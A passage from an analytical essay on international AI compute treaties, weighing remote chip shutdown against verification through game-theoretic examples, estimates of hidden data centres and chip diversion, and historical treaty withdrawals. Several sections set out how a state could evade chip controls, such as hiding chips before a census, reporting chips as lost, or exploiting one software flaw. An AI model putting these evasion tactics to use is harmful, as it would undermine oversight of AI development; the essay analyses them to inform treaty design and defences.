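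The paper wrongly states that cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). The inequality implies a bound of 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third when winning is worth 1.5. This error does not affect the 0.74 threshold.

The first cheater's chance of winning also leads Aarne and Petrie to expect more stability from verification than from rules enforced by the chips. Under verification alone, a bloc that detects cheating can respond at once with its own unrestricted chips, so the first cheater's chance stays close to one half.

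A state could increase its lead by secretly bypassing the enforced rules. It might have to tamper with chips one at a time, which would keep that lead small. But Aarne and Petrie cannot rule out a software flaw that would free many chips quickly, and they think this possibility alone could deter states from joining.

Verification also has a weakness, because it leaves chips unrestricted. If the agreement collapses, those chips can be used for whatever it had prohibited, and the race could be very fast and dangerous. In the model, this danger raises P(doom), which makes cheating less attractive, but that doesn't help if a government cheats anyway.

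Aarne and Petrie prefer detecting cheating to preventing it, but they would reverse that preference if a large violation, even a brief one, could bring a decisive advantage or cause a catastrophe before anyone could respond. They found this implausible in 2025 because nearly instant verification would leave a cheat only hours to succeed. But instant verification covers only the chips that a state has declared. A cheat with a secret data centre might have months, which would make the argument for enforcement through the chips stronger than they allow.

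Their model does not include open withdrawal, but it is easy to add. A state that gives notice also starts a race, and has some chance of winning it. If a leading state would win an openly declared race 80 percent of the time, winning is worth 1.5, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, then the expected value of leaving is 1.08. That is slightly more than the 1 it gets from cooperation, so it gives notice.

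Now suppose the other parties would respond by shutting down the state's chips, which cuts its chance of winning to 30 percent. Leaving openly is then worth only 0.41. The state will cheat if a secret bypass or purge would give it a better than 74 percent chance of winning, and otherwise it will stay. Remote shutdown has made leaving openly worse than staying, so the stability of the agreement now depends on how good the secret option is.

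When the stability condition holds, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to artificial superintelligence has this form, and that a treaty between rational states would therefore probably not need enforcement. If that is right, a shutdown power would add little deterrence and might damage the trust the treaty relied on. But in a trust dilemma, two states that expect each other to race will both race, which is also possible in Gan's model. A government might reasonably want some guarantee that its rival will not be the first to stop trusting the treaty.

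### Chips as hostages

Controlled chips could provide such a guarantee by serving as hostages. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, explains that for a hostage to work, it must be worth more to its owner than the owner would gain by cheating. In one of his examples, an employer wants to train a new employee but fears that the employee will then leave for a better job. The employee can agree to repay part of the cost if he leaves early. If the repayment is larger than his gain from moving, he will stay, and the employer can safely pay for the training.

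By this test, chips worth 100 should be enough to hold a state that values its freedom at 85. They are not enough in the worked example, because the cheating state loses its chips only 40 percent of the time. The simple model assumes that a cheat always loses the hostage. Raub also assumes that the owner loses the hostage only by cheating. Under remote shutdown, a state may lose its chips by leaving the treaty openly, and perhaps even while complying.

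Offering a hostage can also reveal something about whoever offers it. An employee who agrees to repay his training costs if he quits is probably not expecting another job offer. Similarly, a government's agreement to let others control its chips may suggest that it has no plans to leave the treaty, but only if the others are confident that it has no secret bypass. A government that already had one would agree just as readily, since it would have nothing to lose.

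Hostages also fail when the holder overestimates what they are worth to the giver. Parisi (2017) notes that this value can be hard to judge when the hostage has no market price, and Friedman gives a medieval example in *The Hostage Problem*. King Stephen of England took John Marshal's second son, William, as security for an agreement and left with his army. John used the time to bring in supplies and hire troops. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he had another son and could father more. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William. A country with its own chip factories could similarly see its controlled chips as replaceable.

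The holder may also be tempted to seize the hostage without good cause. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), and at greater length in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Williamson explains how hostages help firms trade with each other. A buyer wants goods that require the supplier to invest in specialised equipment, and the supplier worries that the buyer will cancel. To reassure the supplier, the buyer puts up a hostage, something valuable that it forfeits if it cancels. In the basic model, this works best if the hostage is worth as much as the equipment, and worth as much to the supplier as to the buyer.

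But a supplier that wants the hostage has a reason to provoke a cancellation, which it might do by meeting only the bare minimum of the contract or relying on a technicality. Williamson suggests that a king who loves two daughters equally and has to give one as a hostage should give the ugly one, because the holder will be less keen to keep her. Parisi distinguishes hostages from collateral this way. Collateral is generally worth the same to both sides, whereas a hostage should be worth a lot to the giver and little or nothing to the holder.

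Controlled chips can fail that standard in a race, because a government that disables a rival's chips gains from the rival's loss even though it does not get to use the chips itself. If stopping the other bloc's chips would raise a government's chance of winning above the 0.74 in Aarne and Petrie's example, it would have a reason to do so even against a rival that was keeping every rule. The governments most likely to control the chips would therefore be tempted to disable them.

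A government that wanted a pretext could probably find one, for example by treating chips lost in transit as evidence of a secret data centre or by disputing the wording of a rule. It could also use the threat of shutdown to extract concessions. Williamson observes that complex contracts are always incomplete and that firms can exploit the gaps by haggling. Aarne and Petrie similarly worry that if chips lock down unless every approving state signs the next update, any one of those states could demand too much for its signature. They suggest that one state's signature could be enough to extend the current software, but a state might then secretly sign an extension for itself to avoid stricter new rules.

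### Shutting down first

The possibility that a rival will purge its controlled chips, replacing them with ones that can't be shut down remotely, gives the holder another reason to shut them down early. Each replacement weakens the threat of shutdown, and a complete purge ends it. A holder that suspects a purge must therefore decide whether to shut down the remaining chips now or wait for proof that may come too late.

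Suppose a successful purge would do the holder 100 units of harm, and shutting down an innocent rival's chips, or a guilty one's without proof, would do it 30 through retaliation and lost cooperation. If the chance of detection is still 0.4, waiting during a real purge would bring an expected 60 units of harm, so the holder should act early if it thinks a purge is more likely than not. With a detection chance of 0.6, it should wait unless it is at least 75 percent sure. Good monitoring therefore protects honest states from early shutdown as well as exposing dishonest ones. But if the holder expected a successful purge to do 300 units of harm, as it might if it thought losing the race meant losing its independence, it would act early even if it put the chance of a purge at only one in six and the detection chance were 0.4.

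Kaplow and Shavell consider inspectors who sometimes punish the innocent by mistake. People who obey the rules then risk punishment anyway, so it takes less to persuade them to break the rules. Likewise, a state has less reason to comply with a treaty if its rival might shut down its chips on suspicion.

Suppose a state that stays and complies has a 20 percent chance of eventually losing its chips this way, and half of that risk arises before a purge could be complete. Staying now costs 20 instead of nothing. Cheating costs 86 instead of 80, because the rival may act on suspicion even if it has not detected the purge. The state that valued freedom at 70 previously stayed, but it would now lose 20 on balance by staying or giving notice and only 16 by cheating, so it cheats. The shutdown power was meant to keep the state in the treaty, but it has led the state to begin a purge, which makes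 the rival's suspicion correct.

None of the formal models above includes this sequence, but two others come close. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts games in which one state, approaching a decisive advantage in AI, tries to show that it would not use that advantage against another's sovereignty. The other state must decide whether to start a preventive conflict before it is too late, without knowing whether it can trust the first. A government that can shut down its rival's chips faces a similar problem, but a shutdown is far less destructive than war, so the government would probably act on weaker suspicions.

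Fear of retaliation might deter a state from striking first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is large relative to the damage the victim could do in return. Suppose retaliation would do 100 units of damage and the strike has no other downside. If the strike has a 90 percent chance of disarming the victim, the prize must be worth more than about 11 units. If the chance is only 10 percent, the prize must be worth more than 900. The paper argues that the race to artificial general intelligence has no such restraint, because nobody can credibly threaten a second strike.

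Two states that license each other's chips could each retaliate against a shutdown. A government whose chips have stopped still has its signing key, and can refuse to renew the licences its rival needs. With three-month licences, the retaliation might not take effect for up to three months, but the rival could not prevent it by acting first.

This restraint lasts only as long as both states depend on each other's licences. A state that had secretly purged or bypassed its own controlled chips could shut down its rival's without fear of retaliation in kind, which gives the rival more reason to fear a purge. If only one state controls the other's chips, as might happen when a chip-making country licenses its exports, the importing state cannot retaliate in kind. It could protect itself from an early shutdown only by finding other chips or defeating the controls on the ones it has.

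## Technical assessments: whether controlled chips can be replaced or bypassed unseen

A state in that position has to judge whether it could replace the controlled chips or bypass their controls without its rivals noticing. Replacing them requires other chips, buildings, electricity and people, all of which leave traces, but searching for a weakness in the chips' protections that would allow a bypass may leave very few.

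The size of a purge depends on what the treaty forbids. Several proposals ban training runs above a fixed number of arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* reports limits of 10²⁴ in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, and 10²⁷ in two other proposals. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak.

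| Limit (operations) | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A state could break the treaty within a month with a thousand chips under the strictest limit, but would need about 100,000 under the loosest. Overtaking its rivals would be harder than breaking the limit, because it would need enough computing power to stay ahead of whatever they could bring back into use once they found out.

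### Where the chips would come from

A state could hold back chips made before the treaty, smuggle in others or make its own. The research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its worldwide count to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million with no known owner. That number is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

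Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. These smugglers had to evade American officials rather than treaty inspectors inside China, and none of the chips needed an operating licence. Even so, their success suggests that sales records alone would not stop a purge.

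Old chips also stay useful for years. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that developers kept training leading models on earlier generations for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on the generation that includes the H100. A hidden reserve of chips might stay useful even longer if a treaty stopped everyone else from buying better ones.

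Aarne and Petrie would start an agreement with a census of existing chips. They expect the census to find the great majority, because a few large companies hold most chips. But they accept that proving no government has a secret data centre would be very hard, since governments may be able to make companies falsify their records.

If inspectors then tracked every new chip from the factory, almost all hidden chips would be ones that a state had failed to declare when it joined. This affects the fourth step of the objection, in which a state starts its purge once it wants to leave. A government that expected to want a way out would do better to hide chips before the census, because nobody would be counting them yet. Remote shutdown would give it a reason to hide chips, but so would any limit on computing.

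### Signs of a hidden data centre

Data centres turn their electricity into heat, and analysts recognise them in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers or large water chillers, which few buildings of that size have. A site with 1,000 could use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels. A hundred would fit in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

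Electricity records are weaker evidence. Data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The records also belong to utilities in the suspected country, whose government could withhold or alter them, whereas satellite observation doesn't require its permission.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could also expose a secret one. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that, under the rules of the draft by Scher and colleagues, an evader who spread training over many small sites would need about $441 million to secretly develop a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. According to the paper, financial and procurement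 intelligence is well suited to finding such spending. However, a government can hide $441 million in a defence budget more easily than a company can hide it from its auditors.

A secret project also needs engineers. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to watch AI researchers for sudden changes in behaviour, and to look for front companies and for factories that a state might convert into data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective. They would be less effective against a small site, where fewer people know the secret.

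### How likely discovery is, and how soon

The best evidence on satellite detection comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. From this, *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the other parties could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was hiding them. The paper cannot rule out that a state trying to hide its sites could keep ones of 10,000 or even 100,000 secret, although it considers the larger size difficult to conceal.

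Researchers who use only public sources miss many data centres whose owners are not trying to hide them. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, local laws vary on what builders must disclose, and satellite images provide limited information. Intelligence agencies have far better sources, but they do not publish their success rates.

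*Introducing Plan A* (2026) is more optimistic. It describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China jointly track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. If they missed 1.5 percent of today's 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would stay hidden. The group calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, even a successful purge would give a state an advantage only slowly, and the objection to remote shutdown would matter much less. But the 98.5 percent figure assumes that both governments open their companies' customer records, which a state planning a purge would have strong reason to falsify.

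*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* comes from MIRI, the institute behind the draft by Scher and colleagues. It also concludes that several methods together make it highly unlikely that an evader could keep such an operation secret. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* likewise relies on combining methods, and acknowledges that no single one would defeat a determined state. Both papers assume a treaty with strong inspection powers, so their conclusions do not carry over to an agreement that lets a government keep inspectors away from a suspected site.

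Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long rivals would take to discover a secret project. If they had, for example, a 5 percent chance of spotting it in any given month, they would find it 19 percent of the time within four months, 46 percent within a year and 71 percent within two years. The chance of detecting a 12-month purge would then be just below the 47 percent at which giving notice became the better choice in the earlier worked example. A state can best protect itself by moving quickly, so it might convert an existing industrial building instead of constructing a new one.

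Construction may also be the best time to detect a secret data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that this holds even on the seabed, because few firms can make the pressure vessels and observers can track the ships that lay power cables.

### Chips reported as lost

A government that cannot obtain chips secretly might take them from its declared stock and say they were lost. These chips would stop working within three months, when their operating licences expired, but a laboratory could still use them to study the protections away from inspectors. If it found a way to bypass the protections, a store of disabled chips would become valuable.

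Aarne and Petrie note that a state can plausibly claim to have lost chips only if some chips do go missing. If a state has a million controlled chips and ordinary losses are 1 percent a year, it could claim to have lost 10,000 in a year without looking unusual. That is enough for a site at the edge of what satellites reliably detect. If ordinary losses were 0.1 percent, it could explain away only 1,000.

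They therefore suggest several ways to make genuine losses rare. Owners would send failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction, so that a state could not pass off a missing chip as a broken one. Cameras would watch installed clusters, and each chip would log when it was switched off so that inspectors could ask why. Chips could also report their approximate location, and the licensing authority could refuse to renew the licence of any chip that was not at its registered location. A state that has honestly lost a chip gives up nothing when the chip's licence lapses.

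However, the reliability of location reports depends on how well the chip resists tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that reliable reports would probably require better chip security than exists now, and that the method available immediately is for inspectors to count chips by hand.

### Resistance to a determined state

The people who design these protections do not claim they would hold against a government with unlimited access to the hardware. Aarne and Petrie say nobody could regard the sealed enclosure around each chip as perfectly tamper-proof, at least at first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that existing chips could withstand well-resourced states. It estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of protective enclosure and supervising processor in less than two years,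 and then fit them to existing chips.

Chips are hard to secure partly because companies hurry new products to market and customers can rarely judge how secure a product is. Physical protection is also a less developed science than cryptography. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that software meets its specification, but they have no comparable proof that an enclosure will resist every tool in a state laboratory.

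Aarne and Petrie rely on random checks to make up for this. If inspectors test one new device in 1,000, and a state has compromised 1,000 devices during manufacture, the chance of testing at least one of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. The same arithmetic applies to chips already in use, if tampering leaves marks inspectors can recognise. The chance of sampling at least one tampered chip would be 10 percent if a state had tampered with 100 and more than 99 percent if it had tampered with 5,000.

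Tampering with chips one at a time is therefore a poor way to prepare for withdrawal. It is slow, each chip requires skilled labour, and the risk of exposure rises with every chip altered. A government could probably disable the controls on enough chips to run a prohibited model before anyone noticed, but it would struggle to do the same for the number needed to train a leading one.

A single software flaw could let a state bypass the shutdown control on a very large number of chips at once. The state would not have to touch most of them beforehand, so inspecting them would reveal nothing. It could discover the flaw years before it wanted to leave the treaty, keep every chip within the rules in the meantime, and use the flaw on the day its licences ran out. The only evidence would be the research, which might involve a few dozen people and a small number of chips.

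Aarne and Petrie propose several defences against such a flaw.

- Publish the design, and pay outside researchers who report weaknesses.
- Invite expert teams, including intelligence agencies, to attack the production process and reward them if they succeed.
- Require two supervising processors, one from each rival bloc, to agree before a chip runs. This might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 percent of the cost of the chip.
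- Make early software updates expire after as little as a month, so that everyone has to install repairs quickly.

These measures would catch many flaws, but an intelligence agency that found a serious one would have to choose between reporting it for the reward and keeping it secret to preserve its own government's way out of the treaty. Updates can fix only the flaws that their developers know about. Once the other parties stop signing updates for a departing state's chips, they also can no longer fix flaws in those chips.

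No one can reliably estimate, before the chips exist, how likely they are to have a flaw that would let a government bypass the controls unseen. If governments thought such a flaw unlikely, few would spend years looking for one, and the part of the objection about bypassing the controls would be weak. If they thought it fairly likely, each would have to assume that its rivals were looking.

### The timeline of a withdrawal

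The table is based on the assumptions that licences last three months, like the software updates in Aarne and Petrie's example, and that the other parties refuse all renewals from the day of notice. It combines these with Finke's construction times of 4 and 12 months and the notice periods in the two draft agreements.

| Months after notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | The controlled chips stop, at a date that depends on when the state last renewed its licences |
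| 4 | Finke's notice period ends, and a data centre begun on the day of notice is ready if construction takes 4 months |
| 12 | The notice period in the draft by Scher and colleagues ends, and a data centre begun on the day of notice is ready if construction takes 12 months |

With 12 months' notice, the state loses its controlled chips at least nine months before its treaty obligations end. If it began building a replacement site on the day it gave notice, it would have no AI computing for one to four months at the faster pace, or nine to twelve months at the slower one. To avoid a gap, it would have to start building that many months before giving notice. It would also need uncontrolled chips for the site, and collecting them could take longer than construction.

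The lead time could be longer still. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the gigawatt-scale sites in Epoch AI's data take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI records separately when a site first operates and when it reaches a full gigawatt, which may explain part of the difference from Finke's four months. A purge would need much less than a gigawatt, since 100,000 H100s draw somewhat over 100 MW. But a government building in secret could not work as fast as a company building openly.

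The other parties could stagger licence renewals so that a state could not shorten the gap by giving notice just after a renewal. If a third of the licences expired each month, a third of the state's controlled chips would stop each month, whenever it gave notice.

The more a state loses during the gap, the more this timetable favours secrecy. An honest state still has to obey the treaty until the notice period ends, so it loses only computing that the treaty allows. If the chips kept running hospitals and banks under a baseline ruleset, a government might accept several months without its other computing and build its replacement openly. Under Finke's four-month notice, a state that built quickly would have its replacement ready on the day it was free of the treaty. The pressure to start early is greatest when the notice period is long, licences are short and there is no baseline ruleset.

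### Countries that make their own chips

A country with its own chip factories can replace controlled chips without imports that rivals could block or trace, but it is unlikely to manage this in secret. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, nobody can currently build a covert factory capable of making leading AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex. Even smaller factories, if they became possible, would be easier to find than the data centres they supplied. Secretly replacing the controlled chips would therefore require diverting new ones from known factories, where a treaty could place inspectors.

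China is the most important case. Epoch AI could document the smuggling of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the computing power that China had bought legally or produced itself. This implies that those two sources together supplied roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so China's own production must have been smaller than that. Adding the median estimate for smuggling gives a total of about 1.9 million.

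None of those chips appears to be under foreign control, so China would need no purge until it had handed them over or had them refitted. The same is true of the United States, which has far more chips. For both countries, remote shutdown would become a real threat only as controlled chips replaced the old ones, and each would watch how many old chips the other had kept.

Even a country that can make replacement chips needs time to do so. Suppose a state has a million controlled chips and can produce 100,000 uncontrolled ones of equal power every three months. If it starts on the day it gives notice of withdrawal, it has 400,000 after a year and needs two and a half years to replace them all. But it would have enough for a large training run after the first three months.

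Such a state has less reason to hide, because it can survive an open exit. But Aarne and Petrie point out that no country now has a complete domestic supply chain for leading chips. Making these chips requires ASML's machines and high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies produce. Other countries could cut off those supplies when the state gave notice. It might therefore secretly stockpile memory and spare parts beforehand instead of finished chips, and inspectors who counted only chips would miss the stockpile.

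### What a shutdown cannot reach

A government can keep using a trained model after its controlled chips are disabled if it has already copied the model to uncontrolled chips. The model is a file, and running it takes far less computing than training it did. The government would, however, be able to run fewer copies and would find it harder to train a successor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that controlled chips could block the transfer of a powerful model to unapproved hardware, but warn that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract the model.

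A shutdown also leaves researchers' knowledge intact. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that better algorithms will keep reducing the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities, while other advances will let smaller sites supply the same amount of it. A hidden reserve of 10,000 chips that is too small to matter when a treaty begins could be enough to develop those capabilities ten years later.

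## Historical cases: states that gave notice and states that cheated in secret

Engineers can estimate what a government could hide before leaving a treaty, but not whether it would choose to hide it. Governments have faced that choice in arms control before, though in none of the five cases below could a rival switch anything off remotely. Only Germany after the First World War had given a hostage in the full sense, because foreign troops occupied part of its territory to make sure it kept the treaty.

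| State and treaty | Terms for leaving | What the others could do if it left | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | Two years' notice, no reasons | Build more warships themselves | Gave notice in December 1934 |
| United States, ABM Treaty | Six months' notice with reasons | Drop other arms agreements | Gave notice in December 2001 |
| Russia, INF Treaty | Six months' notice with reasons | Build the same missiles themselves | Tested a banned missile from the late 2000s, according to the United States |
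| Germany, Treaty of Versailles | None | Stay in the Rhineland or invade | Rearmed secretly from the early 1920s, openly from 1935 |
| North Korea, NPT | Three months' notice with reasons | Impose sanctions, stop aid or attack | Hid nuclear work, gave notice in 1993, suspended it, and left in 2003 |

### Japan: two years' notice and a secret design

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and Japan's battle fleet to three-fifths the size of the American or British one. Any party could end the treaty for everyone, but no earlier than 31 December 1936. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending it that early.

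Other governments had expected Japan to give notice. Japanese diplomats had spent two months in London arguing against the fixed ratios, and British Official Wireless' *Naval Treaty* quoted The Times, which called the move "universally foreseen". Saito, the Japanese ambassador, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly. It acted alone only after they refused. American officials did not want to punish Japan, and one telegram in the U.S. State Department archive advises against blaming it for "doing something she has a legal right to do". Helfer expects a state that follows the exit procedure to protect its reputation in this way.

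Saito's note also stated that Japan had no intention of expanding its navy. But in August 1934, four months earlier, the naval general staff had secretly decided to draw up plans for four very powerful battleships, according to Navires et Histoire des Marines du Monde's *Les cuirassés de la classe “Yamato”*. In other accounts, the first design studies came after Japan had renounced the treaty. In both versions, Japan began construction only after the treaty ended. Work on the hull of the first ship, the Yamato, started in November 1937, ten months later. The treaty did not restrict ship design, so the planning did not violate it.

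Japan left the treaty openly, but it had not fully complied while it was a party. Finke notes that several parties had violated the treaty in spirit or outright by the time Japan left, and Japan's heavy cruisers were among the ships that exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. The Japanese navy also ordered support ships that it could easily convert into light aircraft carriers, as part of what Haze Gray & Underway's *Auxiliary Seaplane Carriers* calls the "Shadow Program".

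The other powers used the two years' notice to prepare. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that limited battleship guns to 14 inches but raised the limit to 16 if Japan stayed out, which it did. Britain began two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. That October, the United States began its first battleship since the early 1920s, eight days before Japan began the Yamato. By giving notice, Japan therefore lost any head start in construction, which it might have kept by breaching the treaty in secret.

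However, the notice did not specify what Japan would build. An American attaché in Tokyo reported in 1936 that Japan had designs for ships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons, according to NavWeaps, a naval history site. He also passed on the navy minister's secret testimony to parliament that better ships would make equal numbers unnecessary. That year United Press Association's *Secret Building* relayed a London report that Japan planned surprise construction once the treaty ended, but many in London believed that Japan could not afford a giant ship.

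A state can leave a treaty openly and still hide what it plans to do afterwards. Japan's navy kept the Yamato's size secret long after the treaty had ended, and referred to the ship's 18.1-inch guns by a name that implied 16 inches. In October 1942 American naval intelligence still put the ship at 35,000 tons, about half its real size. Analysts raised their estimate to at least 60,000 tons and 18-inch guns only after a reconnaissance flight photographed the ship in February 1944, and some of them found such a ship hard to believe.

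Japan also bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply in 1941 over Japan's expansion in Asia. But nobody had threatened an embargo on Japan for leaving the naval treaty, so this dependence gave it little reason to hide its exit.

### The United States: preparing in public

The ABM Treaty barred Washington and Moscow from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush argued for most of 2001 that it was out of date. Much as Japan had tried with its partners, American officials spent most of that year trying to persuade Russia to leave jointly, according to Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*. Bush reportedly telephoned President Vladimir Putin on 7 December, six days before the formal notice. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), Putin called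 the step a mistake but "not a surprise for us".

The notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, went further than the withdrawal clause required. Besides naming the extraordinary events, it announced that the United States would develop, test and deploy missile defences for its territory, its forces abroad and its allies.

Preparations had begun months earlier. The Pentagon's Ballistic Missile Defense Organization had instructions from early 2001 to plan its tests without considering the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association. By late summer workers were clearing trees for interceptor silos at Fort Greely, an army base in Alaska. The agency's *Record of Decision for Site Preparation Activities at the Missile Defense System* authorised wells, a road and earthworks to "preserve the near term option" of building there, but left construction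 to a later decision.

The treaty allowed each side to add test sites, with up to 15 silos in total, and the administration described Fort Greely as a test site. Gronlund and Wright disputed this in *The Alaska Test Bed Fallacy*. Safety rules prevented test launches from an inland base, so they argued that the silos made sense only as the start of a real defence and would violate the treaty. Russia had said it would take the same view. They worked out from the construction schedule, as any reader of the budget could have, that Washington would have to give notice that autumn or winter, and it did.

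The administration still avoided clearly breaching the treaty. On 25 October the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, announced that the Pentagon had dropped plans to use certain radars in upcoming tests because others might see this as a violation. Boese suggests in *Pentagon Puts Off Missile Defense Testing, Citing ABM Treaty* that the announcement was partly a gesture towards Russia and partly a signal that time for an agreement was short. One of the tests was already behind schedule for technical reasons.

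The United States kept preparing during the six months' notice. On 16 April 2002 Boeing awarded a contract of about $60 million for the silos, and work was to start in mid-June (Arms Control Association, *Missile Defense Test Site Contracts Awarded*). A spokesman told VOA that construction had to wait for the formal withdrawal. The treaty lapsed on 13 June, and officials broke ground two days later (Associated Press, *Ground broken for new silos in missile defense system*, 2002). The first interceptor went into its silo in July 2004, about 31 months after the notice (Lang, *SMDC History*, 2016).

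Russia had warned that more than 30 other agreements could collapse if the United States withdrew unilaterally. It ended up declaring itself no longer bound by START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had never entered into force, and signing a new nuclear weapons agreement with Washington. Because it could not stop the construction, Russia could only respond in kind or complain.

A state leaving an AI agreement would want a similar timetable: prepare the site, give notice, sign the contracts and build when the treaty ends. The United States could follow it in public because publicity did it little harm. If Russia had been able to disable American radars when it received notice, or when it saw the trees being cleared, Washington would have had a reason to hide the work at Fort Greely or to secure other radars first. This is an inference about a situation that never arose, but it suggests that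 the United States could leave openly largely because Russia was in a weak position.

### Russia: secrecy without a hostage

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Putin complained publicly in 2007 that other countries were acquiring such missiles while the treaty bound only Russia and the United States, and Russian officials spoke of leaving.

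Russia stayed in the treaty but, according to American intelligence, was already developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, described how Russia had disguised the tests. It first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted when testing missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Then it fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, but to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia has always denied this and says the missile's range is just under the limit.

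The tests began in the late 2000s. Routine inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States depended on its intelligence services. It raised the matter with Moscow in 2013, publicly accused Russia in 2014 and gave notice of its own withdrawal in February 2019. It said Russia had by then deployed several battalions of the missile. The treaty ended that August, about ten years after the first tests.

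For about half of those ten years, the United States believed that Russia was cheating but kept to the limits anyway, partly because it hoped to bring Russia back into compliance and needed its allies' support. This slow response contributed roughly as much to Russia's head start as late detection did, whereas the earlier worked example assumed that a cheater's advantage ends at detection.

No other state held anything that Russia would lose by leaving openly. The main drawback of giving notice was that the United States could build the same missiles and perhaps station them in Europe again, and Russia would have been blamed for ending a popular treaty. Secrecy postponed both. This matches the case in the worked example where a head start is valuable enough to make cheating worthwhile even if nobody can shut anything down. Critics of remote shutdown therefore cannot treat every secret violation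 as evidence that a state cheated to avoid losing something held hostage.

The American exit resembled the one in 2001. The Pentagon had begun research on its own missile in late 2017, which the treaty allowed. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, citing Russia's breach, but waited out the notice period before testing a ground-launched missile beyond 500 kilometres on 18 August, 16 days after the treaty ended.

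### Germany: rearming under occupation

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Under Article 428, Allied troops would occupy German land west of the Rhine, and bridgeheads on the east bank, for 15 years to guarantee that Germany carried out the treaty. The troops were to leave in stages after 5, 10 and 15 years if Germany kept its obligations. The Allies could keep the troops there longer if they did not feel safe, and could send them back if Germany refused to pay reparations.

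Germany rearmed abroad, where the occupiers could not see. In 1922 German shipyards, with the navy's backing, set up a design office in the Netherlands, where submarine engineers kept in practice by working for foreign customers. From 1925 German pilots trained at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow. The army later opened a tank school near Kazan and a site for testing poison gas, also in the Soviet Union. These operations were small. Lipetsk trained about 120 fighter pilots in eight years, which was far too few for an air force but enough to preserve the skills one would need. Under an AI agreement, the equivalent would be closer to a small laboratory looking for a way to bypass the controls than to an effort to remove them from the whole stock of chips.

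The Allies knew about much of Germany's cheating. Their inspectors found enough violations that the Allies postponed the evacuation of the Cologne zone, due in January 1925, by about a year. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported on the German army's dealings with the Soviet Union. Philipp Scheidemann, a former chancellor, denounced the dealings in parliament, and the government fell. The Allies still withdrew their inspectors in January 1927, as they had just agreed to do. Their last troops left in June 1930, five years early, while the German army's schools in the Soviet Union were still running.

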